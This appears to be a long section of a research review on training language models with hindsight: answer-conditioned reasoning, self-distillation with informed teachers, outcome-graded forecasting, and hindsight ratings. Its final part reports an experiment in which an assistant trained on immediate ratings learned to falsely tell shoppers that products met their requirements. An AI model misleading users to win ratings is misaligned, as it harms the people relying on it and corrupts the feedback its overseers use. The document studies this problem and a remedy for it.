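Mathematics is a good subject for measuring how knowing the result affects what a writer produces, because a program can check the final answer. Many developers make training data by having a model reason through a problem several times, then fine-tune the model on the attempts that reach the right answer. When every attempt fails, a common fix is to show the model the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning written this way with reasoning written without seeing the answer.

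### Reasoning written towards a known answer

Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 problems under each of two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem, and the other also contained the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer, then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the original model scored 95.2%, the copy trained on blind reasoning scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on reasoning written with the answer given scored 78.9%.

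Checking the answers could not have prevented this, because every training example had the right one. The loss is also not explained by length. The answer-conditioned reasoning was usually shorter, but a model trained on blind examples cut to the length of their counterparts still scored 95.0%. The loss grew with difficulty, from 4.9 points on grade-school problems to 27.2 on AIME, a hard high-school math competition. There was no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

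The model trained on answer-conditioned reasoning did worse partly because it more often failed to finish. With a budget of 32,768 tokens, it gave no final answer to 7.4% of the problems, against 0.4% for the blind-trained model. The gap was widest at a budget of about 8,000 tokens and never closed. On problems that both models finished, the answer-conditioned model still scored 9.5 points lower. Although it had trained on shorter reasoning, it wrote more when solving problems on its own, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that it never learned to look for an answer it did not have.

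The researchers trace the harm to reasoning that states the answer early. In 47.4% of the answer-conditioned examples, the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the blind ones. A model trained only on the early-stating examples scored 64.2%, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. When the researchers deleted the line in which each early-stating example first gave the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, the score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

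Blind reasoning on the same problems also contained the answer early in 48.9% of cases, yet a model trained on it scored 94.0%, so an early answer can't be harmful in itself. A number can turn up early in honest work as a guess or an intermediate value. The harmful lines are probably those that state a result before anything in the text supports it, as "the culture grew a resistant organism" does.

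What the prompt asked the model to do mattered more than whether it showed the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the trained model scored 90.7%. Two more neutral prompts led to scores of 93.7% and 94.3%.

The loss varied between models, from 1.2 points for a distilled Llama model to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Models that shifted more towards stating the answer early when they could see it lost more, with a correlation of 0.96 across eight models. Answer-conditioned data raised one weaker model from 79.6% to 82.4%, but blind reasoning raised it to 89.7%. In the most realistic test, Lee and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B the answer only for problems it had failed. Just under half the training data was then answer-conditioned, and the loss was 4.0 points.

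### The same model as teacher and student

All of this was SFT, in which the student copies finished text. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student writes its own text and a better-informed copy of the same model comments on it. Two groups proposed versions of the method within days of each other in early 2026. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the work that followed, describe the version by Siyan Zhao and colleagues:

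1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat y$ of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, a reference solution $y^*$ and an instruction to reason in its own words. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, it computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
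4. The update changes the student and leaves the teacher alone.

At position $n$, write $p_T(v)$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ given $x$, $y^*$ and the attempt so far, and $p_S(v)$ for the student's probability given only $x$ and the attempt so far. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n}\sum_{v}\min\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\ \tau\right).$$

The cap $\tau$ stops any one token from dominating. Without it, the inner sum is the KL divergence from teacher to student. Each update moves the student's probability for a token toward the teacher's.

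Information about the future can reach the student through the teacher's probabilities, even when the student writes the text itself and no reference answer states the outcome. Suppose the student, on the evening of day two, writes "The culture result is" and would most likely continue with "pending". A teacher given the lab report assigns a higher probability to "positive", and the update moves the student in that direction.

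The method is attractive mainly because it needs less compute than GRPO. It gets feedback on every token of one short attempt, whereas GRPO samples several long attempts and gives each a single score. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train models on the same mathematics problems for 50 steps. On Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. But on the 4B and 8B models, self-distillation lowered accuracy by two to three points, while GRPO left it roughly unchanged.

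### Replacing the solution with an unrelated one

If the student learns because of the reference solution, a solution to a different problem should not help it. Three studies from August and September 2026 tested this and found mixed results.

Qwen3 models can run in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering, or in direct mode, where they don't. Experimenters often have a thinking teacher score a student in direct mode, and the two then disagree even when the teacher has no reference. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) varied both the teacher's mode and its reference. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) used a thinking teacher throughout. Li and colleagues kept teacher and student in the same mode for most of their tests.

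The table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics problems. The tests differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Before training | Correct solution | Another problem's solution | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, direct teacher | 35.6 | 59.5 | 67.6 | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, thinking teacher | 35.6 | 59.4 | – | 60.3 |
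| Shrestha and Tessier, 4B, thinking teacher | 35.2 | 57.5 | – | 48.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B, thinking teacher | 80.2 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Li and colleagues, five models, 256-token attempts | 49.6 | 50.5 | 48.9 | – |
| Li and colleagues, five models, 1,024-token attempts | 49.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 | – |

In the top row, the student did better when the teacher's prompt included the solution to a different problem than when it included the solution to the problem being attempted. The same thing happened on all three competition tests with the 4B and 1.7B models, though not when the researchers trained on science questions. This is the strangest result because a teacher in direct mode with no reference would match the untrained student exactly, so at the start the whole training signal comes from what the experimenters add to the teacher's prompt.

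The prompt may be one reason. Whenever Shrestha and Tessier give the teacher a reference, they also tell it to explore different approaches and not to be afraid to backtrack, but they don't tell the student this. Some of what the student learns may come from that instruction rather than from the solution. The jump from 35.6% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers applied a repetition penalty when testing these students but not when testing the original model. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two references.

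Much of the improvement from a thinking teacher seems to come from the difference in mode between teacher and student. Li and colleagues trained students in direct mode with a thinking teacher, then tested them in thinking mode. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the full solution and to 55.4% when it had no extra information.

The correct solution sometimes helps. It raised the score of the 4B model in the third row by nine points. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the correct solution with an unrelated one lowered the score by about two points, to the same level as using no reference. But they trained only one student with each solution. When they averaged three runs, the correct solution's advantage over no reference was 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of references they had tried. Removing the reference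 improved all three science scores for Shrestha and Tessier's smallest model.

The content of an answer can matter surprisingly little. Li and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answers to problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher saw correct answers, and to 42.2% when it saw answers that a fixed rule had made wrong. A second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse with either kind of answer. The researchers also measured how much each kind of reference changed the teacher's predictions before training. An unrelated solution changed them more than three times as much as the correct answer alone (an average KL divergence of 0.054 versus 0.016), and the correct solution changed them most (0.108).

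A gain from hindsight supervision is therefore poor evidence on its own, without a control like the wrong-episode test in robotics.

### Hints, critiques and rubrics

A reference can also reveal less than a full solution. Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it when answering on its own. By that standard, showing a teacher only the final answer is riskiest, and hints or criticism are safer.

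Semih Kara and Oğuzhan Ersoy had a critic model rewrite the wrong steps in each student attempt and copy the correct ones word for word. A teacher with this critique beat a teacher with the reference solution by 5.27 points. Xinlei Yu and colleagues trained a weak model with a strong one. Step-by-step hints led to a score of 71.3 on an exam benchmark, compared with 63.0 for no extra information and 59.5 for the final answer alone.

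Robert and Qader prematurely count their principle among the field's established results. In Shrestha and Tessier's experiments, hints did worst. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the student scored 61.1% after training with full solutions, 66.7% with bare answers and 31.1% with abstract hints of three to five bullet points. Zhang and colleagues compared six references that all ended with the same answer, from the answer alone to a trace of nearly 5,000 tokens. The gains ranged from 2.2 to 3.1 points, with no clear relation to length. The critique may have worked for a different reason, since it was the only one of these references that responded to what the student had written.

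Andrei Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed the teacher another of the student's attempts at the same problem, one that was correct. According to Robert and Qader, success on a single try rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in sixteen tries fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher usually sees an attempt that uses the student's most common method, so rarer methods that also work gradually disappear.

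In June 2026, Siyi Gu and colleagues gave the teacher a rubric instead of the solution. A teacher that has read a worked solution tends to favor its approach, whereas a rubric describes what a good answer contains without specifying how to reach it. Robert and Qader report that students trained this way kept more variety in their reasoning but improved only modestly in accuracy. Rubrics written by people also worked far better than rubrics written by a model, which is discouraging for pipelines that use a model to write thousands of them.

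Self-distillation has a further problem if the rubric was written with knowledge of what happened next, because the teacher sees the rubric's text. A criterion such as "identifies the organism as resistant" would make the teacher more likely to use those words wherever the student's answer came near the subject. The student would then be trained toward the claim even if it had never guessed it, whereas GRPO can reward the claim only after the student happens to make it.

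### Less checking and less doubt

Robert and Qader describe several studies in which informed teachers made students less careful. Simran Kaur and colleagues found that reference solutions lowered the scores of long-reasoning models by up to 17% of their original value. Jeonghye Kim and colleagues found that a teacher with too much information expresses less uncertainty, and that its student then does the same and performs worse on unfamiliar problems.

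Guobin Shen and colleagues explain this with the quantity

$$\log\frac{p_T(\hat y_n)}{p_S(\hat y_n)},$$

which compares the two models' probabilities for the token that the student wrote. If they have the same weights and differ only in the solution, this is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive for words that the solution makes likelier. It tends to be negative for words such as "wait" and "maybe", because a reader who knows the answer has no reason to reconsider. But a student that doesn't know the answer needs to reconsider in order to find it.

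Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the teacher discouraging doubt. All six of their references made words like "wait", "but" and "check" less likely, on average. This happened both in the short, direct attempts, where training helped, and in the long attempts in thinking mode, where it hurt, so it cannot explain the difference. When they removed or reduced the loss on those words, the student used them about as often as before, within roughly 1%, and its accuracy did not improve. Informed teachers fairly clearly discourage doubt, but it is less clear that this is why accuracy falls. The long attempts differed from the short ones in several ways, including how much of each attempt the teacher scored.

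In mathematics, doubt is part of working through a problem, and a correct answer need not express any. On the evening of day two, the answer itself should express doubt. "Resistance is a live possibility" is correct, but the student's answer would become incorrect if a teacher that has read the lab report trained it to drop "possibility". Accuracy on mathematics tests does not measure how often that would happen.

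Zhanming Shen and colleagues propose a fix that might help here. They add a teacher that sees the answer but not the problem, and use it to estimate and remove the part of the signal that comes from the answer alone. Robert and Qader report that the student's expressions of uncertainty then stayed stable. A hospital version could use a teacher that has read the lab report but not the chart.

### An answer that can be derived and an event that cannot

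So far, this section has covered only answers withheld from the student. Hossain and colleagues pointed out that a good enough student could work out such an answer from the problem. But when the future is withheld, it may include events that nothing in the visible past determines.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by telling the writer to derive the answer before stating it. A writer given the same instruction about a culture result can't derive it, and can only produce an argument that happens to reach the correct result.

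Their preferred remedy, to write blind and keep what turns out correct, removes mistakes in mathematics but would do harm here, because it would select for lucky guesses. Of the hundred charts, thirty lead to a positive culture. If a model that sees only the charts predicts "positive" at random 30% of the time, about 9 of its positive predictions and 49 of its negative ones will match the lab result. If we keep only those, positive predictions make up 9/58, or 16%, of the training data, about half the true rate. A model trained on them would understate the risk, and each further round would push its estimate closer to zero. Retrying every chart until the prediction matches would bring the share back to 30%, but each surviving argument would then present a chance result as something the chart implied.

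Even so, some of the teacher's information about later events, which the student doesn't see, can be useful in the next case. How much is useful depends on the kind of events.

### A user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use what a person writes after reading the model's reply. One of their examples starts with a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." The researchers put the complaint into the model's prompt, labeled as a future message, and recompute the probability of each token in the original reply. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_i$ for token $i$ of the reply and $o$ for the user's next message. The training signal is

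$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Tokens that become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, presumably "water is wet" in this case, get a negative signal.

The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations from a collection already filtered for feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. It rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed competitor's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When the researchers used a random sample of conversations, Qwen3-8B's gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and its score on the hard prompts fell by 0.6.

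The replies in these conversations came from older OpenAI models, so the student had to learn from text it had not written. Ordinary SFT, which trains the student to copy the replies, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at follow-up messages unrelated to the model's reply, such as a user asking for 27 times 4 after the model drafts an email. The signal for these messages was close to zero on almost every token. This result is reassuring and contrasts with the large effect of unrelated solutions in mathematics, but it rests on a small set of illustrative examples. The researchers did not train a model on mismatched follow-ups to see how much of the benefit would remain.

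Follow-ups contain both new information and information that was already in the prompt. The complaint about YES or NO refers to an instruction the model had ignored, so a more careful model would not have needed it. A request for a more formal tone may reveal a preference that nothing in the conversation suggested. A model trained on thousands of users can learn only how common that preference is.

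A model trained with a single user can learn that user's preferences. In one test, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual summaries and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version over 85% of the time. This works because the user's preferences carry over to the next conversation.

### What an action led to

A software agent that takes many steps towards a goal usually gets one reward at the end, and GRPO applies it equally to every step. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a teacher, which is a copy of the model from just before the update. The teacher is shown what happened directly after each action and scores the tokens that the agent wrote at that step. The difference between its log-probabilities and the agent's determines whether each token becomes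 more or less likely.

The method also gives more weight to steps where these differences are larger. It averages the absolute size of the differences within each step, then divides by the average for the whole episode. Three equally long steps with averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 therefore get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The GRPO part of the training still uses the final reward.

On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find a product that fits a request, Qwen3-1.7B trained with the method succeeded in 75.2% of tasks, compared with 56.4% under GRPO alone. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the method beat GRPO by more than 20 points with another small model. These large gains do not show that the teacher needed to see the true consequences, because the paper's controlled comparisons change how much weight each step gets and keep the teacher's information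 the same.

A consequence can also be partly luck. Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens one of six identical drawers and finds it there. A teacher that sees this result will probably overrate the choice of drawer. It may also give the step extra weight, since a surprising result is likely to change its predictions most. Zheng and colleagues say that their weights measure how much the teacher's predictions changed, not how much the step contributed to success. Over many episodes, the drawers that turn out to be empty should counteract this, and the agent could learn a reasonable estimate of where mugs tend to be.

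### Training the forecast itself

In all of these methods, hindsight changes what the model says or does. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a forecast that the model makes before it starts a task. After a failed attempt, the student has to forecast what could go wrong with the task, and after a successful one, what knowledge the task will require. The student is given only the task and its setting. The teacher gets the same question along with the finished attempt, the correct answer or solution and, where there is one, a note on the error. It then scores the student's forecast token by token. The model does not have to write a forecast when it is used after training.

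Adding this loss to GRPO, with a weight of only 0.01, raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score on three mathematics tests from 46.2% to 56.3% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 55.1% to 64.6%. The gains on coding and search tasks were between 2 and 8 points. Zhang and colleagues report even larger improvements over some self-distillation methods, but in those runs they also changed the main teacher's input, so the forecast may not account for all of the improvement.

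The method helps most when every attempt at a task fails. All the scores are then equal, so GRPO gets no training signal, but a failed attempt still gives the teacher information about what went wrong. With a 2B model, every attempt failed in 98% of the groups. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended at 0.0% success, and adding the forecasts raised this to 60.6%.

In these experiments, the teacher sees both the correct answer and the model's full attempt, neither of which the model has while it is working. The main comparisons do not separate the effects of the two. Much of what happens later in an attempt also depends on the model's own behavior, such as whether it forgets a unit or misreads a tool's output. The model can learn about these tendencies from repeated attempts in a way that it cannot learn about the behavior of a bacterium.

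The format still suits uncertain events better than a reference answer does. For the woman on day two, a forecast of what could go wrong might read "the organism may be resistant to ceftriaxone", which is true whatever the culture later shows but doesn't indicate how likely resistance is. The student practices listing dangers only after failures, so how often it mentions a danger reflects how common that danger is among failed attempts. A danger behind half of all failures may still be rare if few attempts fail.

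## Training in which the outcome grades the answer

A warning that the organism may be resistant is more useful with a probability attached, and developers can then grade the probability against the lab report without writing a reference answer or a rubric. In the systems below, the developers withhold the outcome from the policy and use it only to score or rank the policy's own answers, so the policy never copies a sentence about a result that is not in the chart. What the policy learns depends on how the developers turn a single outcome into a reward.

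### Forecasting the news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes/no questions about events in the news. Qwen3-32B made four separate forecasts per question by reasoning from articles published before the cutoff, and GRPO compared the forecasts' logarithmic scores. The model that looked up the outcomes had no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise but could not favor forecasts that sounded persuasive.

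On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. It also halved the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 machine-written questions, the Brier score improved by 19%. The trained model scored better on every measure than Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger and did not have this training.

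The untrained model had hardly any forecasting ability, though, since answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The paper also does not compare the trained model with a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of "yes". If a quarter of the events happened, answering 25% every time would score 0.1875, which is close to the trained model's result on both tests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most events people ask about do not happen.

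The model may also have seen some of the outcomes in pretraining. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* notes that Qwen3 has no official cutoff and gives inconsistent dates when asked. Still, if the model had memorized many of the outcomes, it probably would not have started so close to chance.

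In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) applied the same method to hospital notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the database behind CLR-voyance. They split the notes from each of 702 admissions at a random moment before discharge. A language model read only the earlier notes and wrote questions, such as whether the patient would need a breathing tube. In a separate step, it answered them using the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions, and the researchers used the answers to train a small add-on to gpt-oss-120b with GRPO.

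This time the paper includes the constant forecast, which always answers 24.8% and had a Brier score of 0.1996. The untrained model scored almost the same, at 0.1994. Training lowered its score to 0.1453, about level with GPT-5's 0.1457. The reported figures imply that 42 of the 50 test events the trained model rated most likely happened, compared with 41 of GPT-5's top 50 and 32 of the untrained model's.

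These results are better evidence that training on outcomes can teach a model to read a record, but they lack a tougher baseline that predicts each event from how common it is. Death is presumably much rarer than a blood transfusion, for example, and a model could improve a good deal by learning such differences without reading any chart more closely. The 500 test questions also come from only about fifty admissions.

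A newer system lets the model gather its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and blocked search results published after the cutoff. The agent's calibration improved by 30–40%, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

In all these systems the score depends only on the final number, but GRPO applies that score to the reasoning as well. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that this may teach a model to rationalize outcomes rather than reason from the evidence it had. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses rubrics partly because a lucky guess can score well and a well-supported forecast can score badly.

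### How much one outcome can tell

Take the hundred patients with the same chart again, for whom the right forecast of a positive culture is 30%. Suppose the policy also tries 20%. These are the Brier penalties, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Culture positive (30 patients) | Culture negative (70 patients) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

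The worse forecast scores better for 70 of the 100 patients. The better forecast has the better average score only because its lead on each of the other 30 is three times as large as its deficit on each of the 70. The difference between the averages reaches twice its standard error after about 340 such patients.

Averaging works here because the Brier score preserves the size of each win and loss. The standard version of GRPO loses that information because it divides by the spread of scores within the group. In a group of two, that division turns any difference into +1 and −1. An answer of 20% then gets +1 for each of the 70 patients with negative cultures, while an answer of 30% gets +1 for each of the other 30, so training favors 20%. For the same reason, it favors 10% over 20% and 1% over 10%.

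Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked this out for larger groups. Let $q$ be the true probability of the event and $\hat p$ a forecast that earns $r(\hat p,1)$ if the event happens and $r(\hat p,0)$ if it does not. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the group's average reward in each case, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ for the typical spread. The expected advantage is roughly

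$$q\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

If the scores are not divided by their spread, the honest forecast does best. But when the group's forecasts are near 30%, the scores vary more after a positive culture than after a negative one. Dividing by the spread then gives positive cultures too little weight, and the forecasts drift towards zero.

In experiments on invented questions with known probabilities, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 1% for everything less likely than not and 99% for everything more likely than not. When Qwen3-4B was trained to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, its calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO's division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy on the yes/no question was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

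When there are more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability between outcomes, according to *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on another forecasting system. Turtel and colleagues, in their work on news, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* both leave the division out.

The division also complicates a direct test of how much outcome noise hurts. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) took grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. If the answer was 30, the training label was 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, a small model trained on the true answers got about 75% of problems right. The model trained on the random labels got 65% right, slightly worse than the 67.5% from rewarding only the correct format.

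Taken alone, this suggests that training on single outcomes makes a small model worse when there is little data. But Levy trained with the division, and says in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the results for outcome-based training. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm from noise, though it is hard to say by how much.

Levy got better results by training on current Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A price is a much less noisy target than a single outcome, but it contains no hindsight, and traders can make the same mistakes. Because the training rewarded agreement with the market, the test doesn't show that the model forecasts events better.

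### Answers in words

A probability forecast covers only the outcome named in the question. OpenForesight, the dataset used in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, has 52,183 questions with short free-text answers, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model being trained gives one answer and its probability of being right. A small model then checks whether the answer matches the true one. Hindsight should have little effect on this check, because the small model only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton".

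Free-text questions also reward lucky guesses less often. A model that reasons badly still gets yes/no questions right about half the time, but it seldom produces the right name. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions of one kind or the other, only free-text training clearly improved free-text forecasts, raising accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. Free-text training did not help with yes/no questions, so the final training mix includes 2,000 yes/no questions.

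The reward has two parts. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the stated probability. The policy earns

$$R = c + (2cq - q^2),$$

where the part in brackets is a version of the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, that part averages $2pq - q^2$, which is largest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A guess with a 5% chance therefore earns only 0.0025 on average, hardly more than writing "Unknown" with a probability of zero. A model trained on the bracketed part alone did exactly that in about 40% of its answers.

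Adding $c$ raises the value of the 5% guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Stating the honest probability still maximizes the expected reward, because $c$ does not depend on $q$. Training on $c$ alone produced probabilities with an average Brier score below the zero that a model gets by never claiming any confidence. Under the full reward, the policy also learns to guess, much as it would under a rubric that rewards naming the organism, but it tells the reader how unlikely the guess is.

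On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the trained 8B model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though several larger models were more accurate still. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25 percentage points in accuracy from the same training data. It is less clear whether forecasts became more consistent with one another. The improvements on two measures are 44% and 19% in the main text but 15% and 4% in an appendix table. In the same table, forecasts for a question and its opposite were less consistent after training.

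Some of the training questions resolved as early as January 2024, so the answers may have been in Qwen3's pretraining data. If so, training rewarded recall as well as forecasting. The test questions don't have this problem because they resolved after the model's release.

### Advice ranked by next week's prices

The same project avoids long answers because it is unclear how to grade them. *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades them with a language model that is shown what happened. The model being trained is given a chart of a stock's price over twenty trading days, without the company's name or the dates. It writes advice for the next five days, including an outlook, several scenarios with probabilities, a risk estimate and its reasoning. The judge is given the same chart with those five days added and ranks several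 pieces of advice.

A model with 4 billion parameters first learns to copy top-ranked advice from Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model. It then writes its own advice, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to make the advice the judge ranked highest more likely relative to the advice the judge ranked lowest.

The extra five days show whether the price rose, but not whether anyone could have known that it would. It is therefore hard to see how hindsight lets the judge "distinguish sound analysis from lucky guesses", as Cui and colleagues say it does. The judge also has to decide whether the forces that the advice identified drove the price, but it has only a price chart, which wouldn't show whether the cause was instead an earnings report.

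Suppose one adviser is right about the direction 55% of the time and another flips a coin. In weeks when exactly one of them is right, a judge that goes by the outcome would rank the coin-flipper higher 45% of the time. Over many weeks the better adviser still comes out ahead, so rankings can teach a model which direction is more likely.

They are much less suitable for teaching probabilities. Suppose most of the candidates give a 55% chance of a rise and one gives 95%. To the extent that the judge rewards a match with the outcome, the 95% answer ranks first whenever the price rises. When the price falls, that answer is left out of the data that the small model copies, so its overconfidence is never penalised. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the same fault in prediction tournaments. A prize for the best score gives forecasters who are slightly behind a reason to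 exaggerate, even if the scoring rule is proper. To keep forecasts honest, the payment has to rise in proportion to the score.

DPO does count the losing answers, but it uses only the order of the answers, so it has the same problem with 20% and 30%. It builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. There is some direct evidence that training on comparisons can make accurate probabilities worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) took a model with accurate probabilities and trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that could not occur, while training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. The experiment covered one task, one model and one judge, so it does not show how common this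 damage is.

Cui and colleagues tested their model on five technology stocks (Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) in 2017. It predicted the direction of the price correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.7% before training, 51.9% for the large teacher and 56.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These figures leave out periods in which the price moved by less than 1%. The price rose in 160 of the 235 remaining periods, so always predicting a rise would have been right 68.1% of the time. They report this imbalance in an appendix but do not compare the model with that rule.

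The breakdown in the appendix shows that the model predicted a rise 72% of the time, whether the price rose or fell. Someone predicting a rise at random 72% of the time, without looking at the charts, would be expected to match the model's 58% accuracy. The teacher predicted rises less often, which explains much of its lower score. The training data came from 2013 to 2016, which were also good years for stocks, so the model may have learned little about direction except to predict rises often.

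The advice could still have improved in other ways. Another judge preferred it to the teacher's advice 56.8% of the time and to the untrained model's 71.4%. But that judge also saw what happened next, so in a rising market it may have favored whichever model was more optimistic. The paper includes no comparison in which the judge didn't see the outcome.

Language models may differ in how easily luck influences them. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested whether luck affects an agent's next decision through the lessons that models write after seeing an outcome. It did for 6 of 11 models, including Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the other five, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, any effect was small. Cui and colleagues used an older judge, Pixtral Large, and did not test whether luck influenced it.

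### Raters who see the consequences

Hindsight can also correct raters whom the model has misled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the value of advice often depends on what happens after someone follows it. A rater who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict those consequences, partly from what the model has just said. A shopping assistant can therefore get a high rating by exaggerating how good a television is.

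To fix this, *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) shows raters the consequences before asking for a rating. Waiting for real consequences may be slow or harmful, so another language model simulates what the user decides and what follows. The simulated consequences can be inaccurate, but the argument depends on the assistant being unable to influence them except through the user's decision. If the simulator does not read the assistant's claims when working out what the television can do, false claims no longer improve the rating.

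In the experiments, an assistant sees a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The user cannot see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users and raters, and training used 10,000 comparisons.

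Trained on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B learned to tell users that products met their requirements when they did not. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the users' actual score fell to −0.71. When the raters instead knew how the purchase turned out, the users' score rose to 0.18 and ratings stayed high. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

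Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants based on Llama-3-8B, half with each kind of training. Participants rated the assistant out of 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
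| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants could not tell the two assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that hindsight can remove an incentive to mislead, even though participants were assigned their requirements and were not spending their own money.

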